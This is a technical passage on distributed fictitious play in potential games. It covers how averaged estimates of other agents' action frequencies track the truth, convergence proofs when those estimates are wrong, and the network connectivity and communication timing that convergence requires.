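On most networks, an agent has several neighbours whose information differs in age. Eksin and Ribeiro's rule puts positive weight on all of them, including those who are further from the source. Take the line 1 – 2 – 3 – 4 and follow the estimates of agent 4. Agent 3 sees agent 4 directly. Agent 2 averages the rows from agents 1 and 3, say with weight 1/2 each, and agent 1 copies agent 2. But agent 1 has nothing to add, since its row is just agent 2's own estimate coming back. Agent 2's estimate of agent 4 therefore works out as

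v(2,4,t) = ½ f(4,t−1) + ¼ f(4,t−3) + ⅛ f(4,t−5) + …

with some weight left over for its starting estimate. The average age of these frequencies is 3 rounds, compared with 1 if agent 2 simply copied agent 3. For agent 1 the average age is 4 rounds instead of 2.

This echo gets worse on longer lines. If every agent in the middle weights its two neighbours equally, one end's information about the other is on average (N − 2)² rounds old. For 50 agents that is 2,304 rounds, compared with 48 for relaying. But averaging doesn't require agents to use time stamps or know the network's layout.

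### The error recursion

The tracking lemma shows that averaged estimates approach the true frequencies on any fixed, strongly connected network. Swenson and colleagues first proved a version for the population's average play, and Eksin and Ribeiro adapted it to individual frequencies. The lemma holds in any game and for any sequence of actions, so proving it doesn't require knowing whether play converges.

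Fix an agent j and one of its actions. Let x(t) be the true frequency of that action, and let v(t) be the column of all N agents' estimates of it. Let Δ(t) = x(t+1) − x(t) be the change in the true frequency, which is at most 1/(t+1) in size. Steps 2 and 4 of the algorithm then combine into one formula:

v(t+1) = W · (v(t) + Δ(t)eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the column with a 1 in place j and 0 elsewhere, and W is the matrix whose row i contains agent i's weights for estimating agent j's play. Agent j's own row has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, so its estimate of its own play is always the true frequency. Agent j's neighbours see its actions, so their rows are the same as j's. On the line 1 – 2 – 3 with j = 3, the rows of W are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1).

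Now let y(t) = v(t) − x(t)**1** be the column of errors, where **1** is a column of ones. Every row of W adds up to 1, so W**1** = **1**. Subtracting x(t+1)**1** from both sides of the formula therefore gives

y(t+1) = W · (y(t) + δ(t)), with δ(t) = Δ(t)(eⱼ − **1**)

The column δ(t) is 0 for agent j and −Δ(t) for everyone else. When the true frequency rises by Δ(t), every estimate except j's own falls behind by that amount. Averaging then mixes these errors with agent j's error, which is always zero.

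The proof uses only the row sums of W, so the columns need not add up to 1, although they must when agents track the population's average. Aydın, Arefizadeh and Eksin (2021) point out in *Decentralized Fictitious Play in Near-Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks* that requiring this of the columns would force agents to coordinate their weights. They state the lemma without this requirement and for networks that change over time.

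### How old errors fade

If the estimates are correct after round 1, then y(1) = 0, and applying the recursion repeatedly gives

y(t+1) = Wδ(t) + W²δ(t−1) + … + Wᵗδ(1)

So the error from n − 1 rounds ago has gone through n rounds of averaging. To see how much of it is left, imagine a token that starts at agent i and moves at random, going from any agent i to agent l with probability w(i,l). Once it reaches j, it stays there. (Eksin and Ribeiro also read W as a Markov chain of this kind.) Let πᵢ(n) be the probability that the token has not reached j after n steps. Since δ is zero at j and the same everywhere else, agent i's error is

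yᵢ(t+1) = −[πᵢ(1)Δ(t) + πᵢ(2)Δ(t−1) + … + πᵢ(t)Δ(1)]

On a strongly connected network, the token can get from any agent to j in at most N − 1 steps. Let p be the smallest probability, over all starting points, that it does so. This is positive because the agents put positive weight on all their neighbours. The chance that the token is still travelling after N − 1 steps is at most 1 − p, after 2(N − 1) steps it is at most (1 − p)², and so on. So there are constants C and r < 1 with

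πᵢ(n) ≤ C · rⁿ

Old errors therefore decay geometrically, while new errors shrink only like 1/t. On the line of four agents, the chance that the token has not yet reached agent 4 halves every two steps.

### From log t / t to 1/t

Let Dᵢ = πᵢ(1) + πᵢ(2) + …, which is finite because the terms decay geometrically. Agent i's error is at most

πᵢ(1)/(t+1) + πᵢ(2)/t + … + πᵢ(t)/2

Eksin and Ribeiro bound a sum of this kind with Chebyshev's sum inequality. If one list of numbers rises while another falls, the average of their products is at most the product of their averages. Going back in time, the factors πᵢ fall and the steps 1/(s+1) rise, so the inequality applies. The sum is at most Dᵢ times the average step. The steps 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t+1) add up to less than ln(t+1), so

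|yᵢ(t+1)| ≤ Dᵢ · ln(t+1) / t

This is the published rate, O(log t / t), which means at most a constant times log t / t.

The logarithm comes from the method of proof. Chebyshev's inequality replaces every step by the average step, and the average is large because of the big steps in early rounds. But the errors from those rounds have almost vanished, so they should hardly count. To take this into account, split the sum at round t/2:

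- The steps after round t/2 are each smaller than 2/t, so together they contribute at most 2Dᵢ/t.
- The steps up to round t/2 are each at most 1/2, there are at most t/2 of them, and each has a factor of at most C · r^(t/2). Together they contribute at most C · t · r^(t/2) / 4, which soon becomes negligible.

So the error is O(1/t). *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (2022) contains a similar general lemma for another problem, which bounds a geometrically weighted sum of slowly shrinking steps by a constant times the latest step. Swenson, Eksin and colleagues also separate recent changes from old ones, in a version of fictitious play with a fixed step size.

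The ages of the frequencies give an even simpler bound. Agent i's estimate is an average of j's past frequencies, where the weight on the frequency from n rounds ago is the probability that the token reaches j on step n + 1. The average age under these weights is Dᵢ. A frequency that is n rounds old is off by at most n/t, so the estimate after round t is off by at most Dᵢ/t. For agent 1's estimate of agent 4 on the line of four, Dᵢ = 4, so the bound after about 1,000 rounds is 0.004. Splitting the sum gives a bound of 0.008, and multiplying Dᵢ by the average step gives about 0.026.

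### A missing constant

Eksin and Ribeiro's proof instead measures the decay by subtracting W's limit from W and taking the spectral radius of the result, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The proof assumes that each round of averaging shrinks the error by at least this factor. That is true for symmetric matrices, but W is generally not symmetric.

The three-agent line is a counterexample to the inequality. For estimates of agent 3, every row of the limit of the powers of W is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting this limit from W leaves a matrix with first row (0, 1, −1) and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are zero. The inequality then implies that agent 1 never makes an error about agent 3, but its estimate is off by 1/2 after round 2. Swenson, Eksin and colleagues also treat the spectral radius as if it bounded each step.

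Adding a constant factor repairs the bound. For any r above the spectral radius, there is a constant C such that, after n rounds of averaging, an error is at most C · rⁿ times its original size. The constant is needed because an error may not shrink in the first few rounds. It changes the size of the bound but not its order, so Eksin and Ribeiro's O(log t / t) bound still holds.

### Wrong starting estimates

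Eksin and Ribeiro's lemma assumes that all initial estimates are correct. Swenson and colleagues satisfy the same condition by setting every frequency and estimate to zero before the first round. The early estimates may not add up to 1 as a result, but their proof allows for this.

The assumption is unnecessary. Wrong starting estimates add the term Wᵗy(1) to the error. Agent j knows its own frequency, so this term is also zero at j, and for agent i it is at most πᵢ(t) times the largest starting error. The term decays geometrically and soon becomes much smaller than 1/t. On the three-agent line, it disappears after one exchange because agents 1 and 3 replace their estimates of each other with agent 2's correct figures.

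However, a brief error can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose all three agents on the line play B in round 1. With correct estimates, they would play B forever. But suppose agents 1 and 3 each wrongly believe that the other played A. Both then play A in round 2, while agent 2, who has seen only B, plays B again. After the exchange, agents 1 and 3 learn that the other's frequency of A in round 1 was zero, so they go back to B. Agent 2 has just seen both of them play A, so it switches to A.

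After round 3, each agent has played A once in three rounds. Agents 1 and 3 still use each other's round-2 frequencies of 1/2, so they face a sum of 5/6 and play A. Agent 2 faces a sum of 2/3 and is indifferent. If it plays A, all three play A from round 4 on. If it plays B, they miscoordinate for two rounds and all play A from round 6 on. Either way, two estimates that were wrong for one round have moved the team from all-B to the better equilibrium, all-A.

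## Why does play still converge when the estimates are wrong?

In histogram sharing, an agent's estimates are slightly out of date in every round, so it may choose an action that is not a best response to what the others have done. The full-information proof does not cover this, because step 2 relies on every agent getting the largest available gain. The summation proof handles these errors by adding up the agents' losses from them and showing that the total is finite. The continuous-time proof instead compares play with an idealised process without rounds, and it requires only that the errors vanish, however slowly.

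### What a wrong estimate costs

Let ε(t) be the largest tracking error after round t, so that every agent's estimates of the others are within ε(t) of f₋ᵢ(t). As in the full-information proof, Φ can stand in for every agent's payoff. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so they cannot jump. There is a constant K, known as a Lipschitz constant, with

|Φ(k, p₋ᵢ) − Φ(k, q₋ᵢ)| ≤ K · (distance between p₋ᵢ and q₋ᵢ)

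for every agent i and every action k.

Suppose agent i plays k, its best response to the estimates, although l is the best response to the true frequencies. Replacing the true frequencies with the estimates changes each action's payoff by at most Kε(t). Since k is at least as good as l against the estimates, the agent's loss from playing k instead of l against the true frequencies is at most 2Kε(t).

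The three agents on a line show how this works. A is better than B by 3s − 2, where s is the sum of the other two agents' frequencies of A. Before round 3, agent 1 believed that s was 0.5 and played B, but s was really 1, so its loss was 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. An error of 1/2 in s shifts 3s − 2 by 1.5, so the loss could not have exceeded 1.5. (Agent 1's payoff in that round fell by 4, because both other agents happened to play A. The proof only involves the loss against their frequencies.)

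Many errors cause no loss because they don't change which action an agent plays. After round 3, agents 1 and 3 still have wrong estimates of each other, but the estimated and true sums are all above 2/3, so everyone plays A. The only loss in the run is agent 1's in round 3.

### Adding the losses to the sum

Let ℓ(t) be the total loss of all agents when they choose their actions for round t+1. With full information, the first-order part of the change in Φ was β(t)/(t+1). Now each agent's gain falls short of the maximum by its loss, so

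Φ(f(t+1)) − Φ(f(t)) = [β(t) − ℓ(t)]/(t+1) + e(t)

where e(t) is the same kind of second-order error as before, at most C/(t+1)² in size. On the line, β(2)/3 is 0.5, ℓ(2)/3 is 0.33 and e(2) is −0.08. So Φ rises by only 0.08 in round 3, compared with 0.75 when all agents see everything.

Adding up the changes as in step 3 gives

Σ β(t)/(t+1) ≤ 2L + C + Σ ℓ(t)/(t+1)

where L is again the largest absolute value of Φ. Since ℓ(t) is at most 2NKε(t), the sum on the left is finite whenever the sum of ε(t)/t is. Steps 4 and 5 then work without any change, since neither depends on how well the agents chose their actions. So the distance between f(t) and the set of Nash equilibria tends to zero.

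Swenson and colleagues gave this proof in *Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play* for errors of order log t / tʳ, where r can be any positive number. The sum of log t / t¹⁺ʳ is roughly 1/r², which is about 1 for r = 1 and about 10,000 for r = 0.01, but always finite. Their main theorem concerns agents who respond to the population's average play. They then generalise it to agents sorted into classes, and ordinary fictitious play is the case where every agent forms a class of its own. (Their definition of the best payoff already subtracts the payoff from following the frequencies, and the proof then subtracts it again. The argument is correct if the definition contains only the maximum.)

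Eksin and Ribeiro use the same argument for histogram sharing. They let payoffs depend on a state of the world that agents may be unsure about. When everyone knows the state, their Theorem 2 reduces to the claim that, in any finite potential game, the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria if agents share histograms over a strongly connected network and start with correct estimates. By the tracking lemma, the error is of order log t / t, which is smaller than the argument requires.

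Wrong starting estimates do not prevent convergence, since the errors they add also have a finite sum. The sharper bound on the tracking error, D/t for a constant D that depends on the network, also limits the total effect of the delays. The numbers 1/(t(t+1)) add up to 1, so the delays add at most a fixed multiple of D to the bound on the sum of gaps. On a long line D is large, but this multiple does not grow with the number of rounds.

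### Errors that shrink too slowly to add up

Suppose agent i only occasionally receives reports about a distant agent j, each giving j's exact frequencies at that moment. If the last report came in round m, agent i's estimate in round t can be off by (t − m)/t. The time between reports therefore determines whether the summation proof applies.

| When reports arrive | Largest error around round t | Sum of error/t |
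|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1, 4, 9, 16, … | about 2/√t | finite |
| After round m, the next comes m/ln m rounds later | about 1/ln t | may be infinite |
| Rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, … | about 1/2 | may be infinite |

If the reports come in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the error need not vanish, and neither proof applies. In the middle row the error does vanish, but the sum of 1/(t ln t) grows without limit, though so slowly that going from a million rounds to a trillion adds only about 0.7. The bound on the sum of gaps is therefore infinite and rules nothing out. In *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms*, Swenson and colleagues mention noisy channels and links that fail at random as cases where errors may shrink too slowly for the earlier theorem to apply.

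If the losses have an infinite sum, Φ could in principle keep falling by tiny amounts and rising again forever. The summation proof cannot rule this out because it uses only the size of the losses, not where in the strategy space they occur. The continuous-time proof relies on that location.

### Fictitious play in continuous time

In round t+1, the frequencies move by (a(t+1) − f(t))/(t+1). If we treat that round as lasting 1/(t+1) units of time, the frequencies move at velocity a(t+1) − f(t), straight towards the agents' current best responses. Total time then grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of rounds, reaching about 8.8 after 10,000 rounds and about 13.4 after a million. Because each round is shorter than the last, play looks more and more like continuous motion.

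If τ is the time on this clock and b(x) is the set of all profiles in which every agent best-responds to x, possibly by mixing, the continuous motion satisfies

dx/dτ ∈ b(x) − x

These are the best-response dynamics. They form a differential inclusion, which is like a differential equation but allows a set of velocities at each point. The set is needed because an agent with tied best responses can move towards any of them.

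In the three-agent example, if every agent's frequency of A is above 1/3, all the agents move towards A and each frequency follows dx/dτ = 1 − x. The distance to 1 shrinks like e^(−τ), which is a constant divided by t after t rounds. This matches the frequencies of 1 − 1/t in the full-information run.

Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, credit Brown's 1951 chapter, which introduced fictitious play, with the observation that play follows these trajectories, apart from mistakes that become negligible as the steps shrink. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, developed this observation into a general theory.

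In continuous time, the potential argument becomes very simple. There are no second-order errors, so along any solution

dΦ/dτ = β(x)

and Φ rises whenever x is not a Nash equilibrium. A function that changes in only one direction along all solutions, except on some target set, is a Lyapunov function for that set. (By convention Lyapunov functions fall, so strictly speaking it is −Φ.)

### What small errors can do in the long run

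Actual play solves the dynamics only approximately. Joining the points f(t) by straight lines on the new clock gives a continuous path, but each segment heads for a best response to the profile where it began, and when players use estimates, its target may differ slightly from that best response. Benaïm and colleagues call such paths perturbed solutions if they meet the following condition. At almost every time τ, the path's velocity must be within δ(τ) of a velocity that the dynamics allow at some point within δ(τ) of the path, and δ(τ) must tend to zero. They also allow random noise, as long as it averages out over any fixed stretch of the clock.

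Small perturbations can matter a great deal over an infinite time. A path that would have settled at one point may get nudged away, drift along, get nudged again, and end up somewhere no exact solution would have taken it. Chain recurrence describes what is possible. A closed and bounded set is internally chain recurrent if it is possible to get from any of its points to any other by following exact solutions inside the set, with small jumps in between. It must be possible however small the jumps have to be and however long each stretch between them has to last. (Benaïm and colleagues call such sets internally chain transitive.)

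A single equilibrium is chain recurrent because a solution can stay there. In the three-agent example, the path of equal frequencies from the mixed equilibrium at 1/3 to all-A is not chain recurrent. A small jump away from 1/3 lets a solution move to all-A, but it cannot return, because the dynamics bring play back to all-A after each small jump away from it. In Shapley's three-action game, by contrast, the six-sided loop is chain recurrent because a solution can go around it forever.

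The limit set theorem of Benaïm and colleagues connects this to play by showing that the points a bounded perturbed solution keeps coming back to always form an internally chain recurrent set. So to prove convergence, it is enough to show that such sets contain only equilibria.

### Why the errors only have to vanish

For potential games, convergence can be explained round by round, without chains. In the three-agent example, Φ is 6 at all-A, 3 at all-B and 2 at the mixed equilibrium. No equilibrium has a value between 4 and 5, so the gap β is at least some positive number g at every profile whose value lies in that band. Eventually, the sum of the loss ℓ(t) and the second-order term C/(t+1) stays below g. From then on, Φ rises in every round that starts in the band, and the steps are too small to jump across it, so once Φ is above 5, it can never drop below 4 again.

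Losses can lower Φ only when play is close to an equilibrium, and there they can lower it only slightly below that equilibrium's value. By the same reasoning, Φ(f(t)) cannot fall infinitely often through a band of values that contains no equilibrium value. It would have to do so if it kept swinging between two different levels, so it converges.

The frequencies then cannot keep leaving the equilibria either. By step 5 of the full-information proof, an excursion that begins in round T lasts at least cT rounds, for some constant c. During the excursion, the gap stays above some positive g, and in late enough rounds the errors offset less than half of it. The excursion therefore raises Φ by at least about ½g · ln(1 + c), no matter how late it begins. Since Φ converges, only finitely many excursions can occur.

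This argument uses no rate, but it does need a band free of equilibrium values between any two levels of Φ, so those values must not fill an interval. Suppose they did, and the equilibria formed a curve along which Φ fell steadily from 1 to 0. No player on the curve could gain by deviating, so best responses would not push Φ back up, and tiny errors could carry play down to the bottom. Play might then leave the curve, climb to the top by best-responding and start again. If the errors had an infinite sum, this could repeat forever. The summation proof needs no such condition because the losses can lower Φ only by a finite total.

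The general theory contains the same condition. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) states that if the Lyapunov function's values on the target set contain no interval, every internally chain transitive set lies inside the target set. *On Robustness Properties in Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play* (2015) adds that the function is constant on each internally chain transitive set, so play cannot keep moving between equilibria with different values of Φ.

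Finite potential games always meet the condition. At an equilibrium, each agent is indifferent between the actions it mixes, so shifting a little probability between them does not change Φ to first order. This makes the equilibrium a critical point of Φ among the profiles that use only those actions. For each choice of actions, Φ is a polynomial in the agents' probabilities, so it takes only finitely many values at its critical points. There are also finitely many such choices. Therefore, even a game with infinitely many equilibria has only finitely many equilibrium values of Φ.

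### Weakened fictitious play and a missing step

In weakened fictitious play, agents may choose actions that fall short of a best response, provided the shortfall tends to zero. Van der Genugten introduced it in 2000 to speed up fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games, and proved convergence only for those games and for particular sequences of shortfalls. Leslie and Collins allowed the shortfalls to vanish at any rate and the steps to be any sequence that tends to zero but has an infinite sum. Under these conditions, the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria in potential games, in two-player zero-sum games, and in almost all two-agent games where one agent has only two actions.

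The proof has a gap, though. It relies on the claim that as the permitted shortfall shrinks, all the permitted strategies approach exact best responses at the same rate for every profile. In the three-agent example, when s = 0.67, A is better than B by 0.01. An agent who plays B therefore has a shortfall of only 0.01, but B is far from the best response, A. For any positive permitted shortfall, some profiles near the tie at s = 2/3 have this problem.

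In *Robustness Properties*, Swenson, Leslie and colleagues repaired the proof. B may be far from the best response at s = 0.67, but it is an exact best response at s = 2/3, which is only 0.0033 away. The definition of a perturbed solution allows such a shift, so they must show that a small enough shift always suffices. They divide the profiles into finitely many regions, according to which actions are best responses at or near them. Within a region, all other actions fall short of the best response by at least some fixed ξ. A strategy with a shortfall of at most ε can therefore give those actions a total probability of at most ε/ξ, which tends to zero with ε.

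By their robustness theorem, play converges to a chain recurrent set of the corresponding continuous-time dynamics if the shortfalls vanish. The theorem covers a family of rules in which agents respond to a forecast based on a running statistic of past play, such as the frequencies. For distributed fictitious play, the shortfall is at most 2Kε(t), so the agents' estimates only have to become accurate in the limit. This gives the result in the middle row of the table of reports, that play converges in any finite potential game even if the errors have an infinite sum.

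The same result applies to other sources of error. Leslie and Collins point out that agents can estimate the payoffs of their own actions instead of the other agents' frequencies, as long as the payoff estimates become accurate. This helps in large games, where the work needed to compute an expected payoff exactly can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Lambert and colleagues studied a sampled version of fictitious play in which each agent averages payoffs over random draws from the others' records, but the number of draws per round has to grow faster than √t. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games*, need only one draw per round. Each agent blends the new draw into a running estimate, and the old draws remain useful because expected payoffs change slowly. They prove convergence with probability 1 by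 showing that this method is a case of weakened fictitious play.

### What the estimates and the game must each provide

The two proofs compare as follows.

| | Summation proof | Continuous-time proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error ε(t) | sum of ε(t)/t is finite | ε(t) tends to zero |
| Values of Φ at equilibria | no condition | must not fill an interval |
| Steps | their squares have a finite sum | tend to zero, with an infinite sum |
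| Bound on the sum of β(t)/t | yes | no |

The steps of ordinary fictitious play satisfy both conditions. Leslie and Collins also consider steps like 1/√t, which give more weight to recent actions. The squares of these steps have an infinite sum, so the second-order errors alone are enough to make the summation proof fail. However, the summation proof gives an explicit bound, while the continuous-time proof does not show how long convergence takes.

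Both proofs treat the estimates separately from the game. The communication protocol has to make the tracking errors small, and histogram sharing does this in any game. An engineer who replaces the averaging rule with another protocol therefore only has to check the errors again.

Play converges only in games where nearly correct best responses lead to equilibrium, and better communication cannot remove this requirement. In Shapley's game, for example, the frequencies of play keep cycling even if every agent sees every action.

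Play with wrong estimates may not converge even if every exact solution of the continuous-time dynamics approaches an equilibrium. For example, a point might move clockwise round a circle and slow to a stop at the top. Every exact solution ends at the top, but a tiny push past it sends the point round again. The whole circle is therefore chain recurrent, and errors that vanish slowly enough could keep the point circling forever. Leslie and Collins left some classes of games out of their theorem for this reason. Berger had shown that exact solutions converge in those games, but the limit set theorem requires a stronger condition. A potential rules out such circles, as well as Shapley's cycle.

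### Agents who act at different times

So far, all agents have acted in every round. Without a shared clock, some will act more often than others. Asynchronous learning usually requires an extension of the continuous-time theory, such as the one used in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (2022). In *Robustness Properties*, Swenson and colleagues avoid this extension by treating the difference in timing as another estimation error.

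In the model, each agent is active in some rounds and idle in others. An active agent best-responds to the others' current action frequencies, and an idle one repeats its last action. An agent's frequencies count only its active rounds. The theorem is that in a potential game, the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria if every agent is active infinitely often and the ratio between any two agents' numbers of active rounds tends to 1.

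The proof lines up the agents' actions by number instead of by time, so that everyone's 1,000th action belongs to the same imaginary round. Suppose agent i is about to take its 1,001st action when agent j has taken 1,100. Agent i responds to j's frequencies after 1,100 actions, but in the imaginary round it would respond to those after 1,000. The frequency of any one action differs by at most 100/1,100, or about 0.09. If the ratio of the two counts tends to 1, this error tends to zero, and the robustness theorem applies. The theorem sets no rate, so the ratio may approach 1 arbitrarily slowly.

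Swenson and colleagues give two ways to meet the condition. If every agent waits a random time between actions, drawn independently from the same exponential distribution, the ratios tend to 1 with probability 1. If the agents' clocks run at different speeds, an agent can pause whenever it gets more than a set number of actions ahead of the slowest agent. This keeps the differences between the counts bounded, but every agent has to know the slowest agent's count. Timing errors and network errors can also occur together, for instance when neighbours exchange messages at irregular times.

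In potential games with up-to-date frequencies, the pausing is unnecessary as long as every agent acts at least once in every m rounds, for some fixed m. An agent who acts alone raises Φ by exactly its gain divided by the new length of its record, and agents who act in the same round add only second-order errors. These errors have a finite sum, so the gains divided by the record lengths do as well. An excursion from equilibrium that begins in round T still lasts at least a fixed fraction of T rounds. At any time during it, some agent has a gain above a fixed size, and that agent acts within m rounds, before its gain can change much. Each excursion therefore adds at least a fixed amount to the finite sum of gains divided by record lengths, so only finitely many can occur. The frequencies thus converge to the set of equilibria, even if one robot acts three times as often as another.

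## How connected must the network be?

Both convergence proofs need the tracking errors to vanish, which requires each agent to keep receiving information about the others. On a fixed network, strong connectivity guarantees this because it lets the random token in the tracking lemma reach every agent. Eksin and Ribeiro assume strong connectivity so that every agent eventually learns the actions of all the others.

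Without a path for messages, errors can last forever. Suppose two agents each get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and no link joins them. Agent 1 believes that agent 2 always plays A, and agent 2 believes that agent 1 always plays B. Nothing corrects these beliefs, so agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B in every round. The frequencies converge, but to a profile from which either agent could gain 1 by switching. The equilibrium gap stays at 2, and Φ never rises because the agents' total loss from their wrong estimates also stays at 2.

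A one-way link may not help. Suppose agent 2 also gets a bonus of 2 whenever it plays B. The game still has a potential, namely Φ plus 2 whenever agent 2 plays B. Agent 2 now does best with B whatever agent 1 does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play B. But suppose agent 2 plays A in round 1, agent 1 knows this, and agent 2 can receive messages but not send them. Agent 1 then responds to that one A forever, even though every estimate was correct at the start.

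This example extends to any network that is not strongly connected. If messages cannot travel from agent j to agent i, then i and j can play this game, with i as agent 1, while everyone else receives a constant payoff. Strong connectivity is therefore necessary, as well as sufficient, for a protocol that must work in every potential game.

Agent 1 might notice that it expects a payoff of 1 in each round and gets 0, but fictitious play does not use this information, and in some applications the agent cannot observe it. Swenson, Eksin and colleagues assume that agents cannot measure their payoffs, and give the example of a group of drones that agree on targets by radio before they fly anywhere.

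### Who needs to hear from whom

A particular game may require a less connected network. Agent j affects agent i's choice if j's action changes how much i gains by switching between at least one pair of i's actions. If j's action only adds the same amount to all of i's payoffs, errors in i's estimate of j's behavior don't change i's choice. The proofs therefore only require that messages can reach i from every agent that affects its choice.

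In a potential game, this influence is always mutual. Let agent i choose between k and l, and agent j between m and n, while the others stay fixed. When j switches from n to m, i's gain from switching from l to k changes by

Φ(k, m) − Φ(l, m) − Φ(k, n) + Φ(l, n)

The expression stays the same when i and j are swapped, so if i needs information about j, then j needs information about i, and messages must travel both ways. If agents 1 and 2 affect each other's choices, and so do 2 and 3, then messages can also travel in both directions between 1 and 3 through 2. Strong connectivity is therefore unnecessary only when the game splits into groups that don't affect each other's choices, such as two teams of robots in separate buildings. Each group then needs paths among its own members, though these may pass through agents outside the group.

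When agents average their estimates, a path alone is not quite enough. Suppose agent 1 averages two rows for agent 3, one from agent 2, who passes on news of agent 3, and one from agent 4, who receives no messages. If the weights are 1/2 each, half of agent 1's estimate of agent 3 is always agent 4's original guess. Agent 1 must either leave out such rows or use time stamps and copy the newest row. This problem cannot arise on a strongly connected network, because news of agent 3 reaches everyone.

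### Links that come and go

Robots move, and radio links open and close. Arefizadeh and Eksin (2019), in *Distributed Fictitious Play in Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks*, extended the tracking lemma to changing networks under three conditions, which Aydın and colleagues also use:

1. The links that open infinitely often form a connected graph.
2. Each of these links opens at least once in every T rounds, for some fixed T.
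3. Every weight that an agent uses is at least some fixed η > 0.

The network does not have to be connected in any single round. An agent may hear from nobody in a given round, so each agent keeps some weight on its own previous estimates.

The token argument still works. The token traces an estimate back to its sources, so it moves backwards through the rounds. In each round it stays where it is with probability at least η, and it crosses any particular open link with probability at least η. A route to agent j has at most N − 1 links, and the token never has to wait more than T rounds for the next one. Within (N − 1)T rounds, it therefore reaches j with probability at least η^((N−1)T). Old errors decay geometrically, as on a fixed network, and the tracking error is again O(log t / t), or O(1/t) with the sharper sum. (Arefizadeh and Eksin's appendix includes the constant that is missing from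 Eksin and Ribeiro's proof, although their main argument then drops it.)

The guaranteed probability can be very small. With five agents, T = 5 and η = 1/2, it is about one in a million for every 20 rounds. Arefizadeh and Eksin simulated five agents who had to cover five targets on a star or ring network whose links opened one at a time. The agents settled on separate targets after about 50 rounds on the star and 57 on the ring, and their estimates improved at the same rate as on the fixed versions of these networks.

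The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent hears from a neighbour in every round, but in round t gives the report a weight of only 1/(t+1)² and keeps the rest on its own previous estimate. The weight on its original guess is then (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which tends to 1/2, so the original guess still makes up about half of the estimate after many rounds.

The first condition can fail when the network depends on what the agents do. If two robots can talk only when they are in the same place, and each wrongly expects the other to be somewhere else, they may never meet and correct the mistake. *Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization with State-Dependent Communication* (2010) gives a similar example from distributed optimisation, in which two agents, with probability 1, communicate only finitely many times. That example uses a constant step size, and according to the paper,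 shrinking steps might avoid the problem. Shrinking steps would not help the robots if they never exchange a first message.

### Why agents need not coordinate their weights

Many averaging algorithms are meant to bring agents to the average of their starting values, which requires both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix to add up to 1. Suppose agent 1 starts at 1 and agent 2 at 0. Agent 1 gives each value the weight 1/2, while agent 2 gives 1/4 to agent 1's value and 3/4 to its own. Both rows add up to 1, but the columns add up to 3/4 and 5/4. The agents end up agreeing on 1/3 instead of 1/2, because agent 2's starting value counts for more.

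When agents track agent j's frequencies, their target is j's own figure, which j never revises in response to others, so Arefizadeh and Eksin call agent j "stubborn". In the example, if agent 1 puts all its weight on itself and agent 2 gives agent 1 any positive weight, both agents end up at 1, and the size of agent 2's weight affects only how quickly they get there.

This spares the agents much negotiation. An agent that hears from three others can give each of them, and itself, a weight of 1/4. To make the columns add up to 1 as well, it would need to know how much weight everyone else was giving to each sender. On a changing network, the agents would have to agree on the weights again in every round, which Arefizadeh and Eksin consider unrealistic.

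### How rarely can agents communicate?

Convergence does not require links to reopen within T rounds. If agents relay time-stamped frequencies, an estimate that is d rounds old is off by at most d/t, so its age may grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than t. For a link that opens in round m and next in round m′, the ratio m′/m must therefore tend to 1. The same condition is enough on a longer route, because waiting for each link multiplies the round number by a factor that tends to 1, and the product of at most N − 1 such factors also tends to 1.

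For instance, the k-th pause between messages can last k² rounds. Agents then communicate only about 144 times in the first million rounds, and by the end their estimates of their neighbours are off by at most about 0.02.

A similar condition appears in *Communication/Computation Tradeoffs in Consensus-Based Distributed Optimization* (2012). In that paper, the k-th pause in communication lasts kᵖ rounds, so a pause around round t lasts roughly t^(p/(p+1)) rounds, and the steps shrink like 1/t^q. The method still converges if p/(p+1) < q, which means the agents move less and less from one pause to the next. With steps like 1/√t, p must be below 1. The steps of fictitious play shrink like 1/t, so every p satisfies the condition.

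Contact only after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is too rare to guarantee convergence. Even in the two-agent matching game, play can fail to converge if one agent starts with A and the other with B.

| Contact after round | Agent 1's frequency of A | Agent 2's frequency of A | Actions until the next contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B, A |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A, B (both indifferent) |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | B, A |
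| 8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | A, B |
| 16 | 11/16 | 5/16 | B, A |
| 32 | 11/32 | 21/32 | A, B |

After each contact, both agents switch to match what the other has mostly played, and they keep playing the new action until the next contact. They miscoordinate in every round, and each agent's frequency of A eventually swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. If they made contact in every round, they could still miscoordinate forever, but their frequencies would settle at the mixed equilibrium of 1/2 each.

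More generally, if the number of rounds grows by a factor of r between contacts, the frequencies can swing between 1/(1+r) and r/(1+r). For r = 1.01, they can swing between 0.4975 and 0.5025. The swings vanish only if r tends to 1, so no weaker condition than this on the timing of contacts would guarantee convergence in every potential game.

### Links that fail at random

Suppose each message gets through with probability p, independently of the others. With probability 1, outages of every length eventually occur, so no fixed T works and Arefizadeh and Eksin's second condition fails. But the longest outage in the first t rounds lasts only about ln t / |ln(1 − p)| rounds, which for p = 0.6 is about 10 rounds out of the first 10,000. If agents relay time-stamped frequencies, the errors are therefore of order log t / t with probability 1, and both convergence proofs apply.

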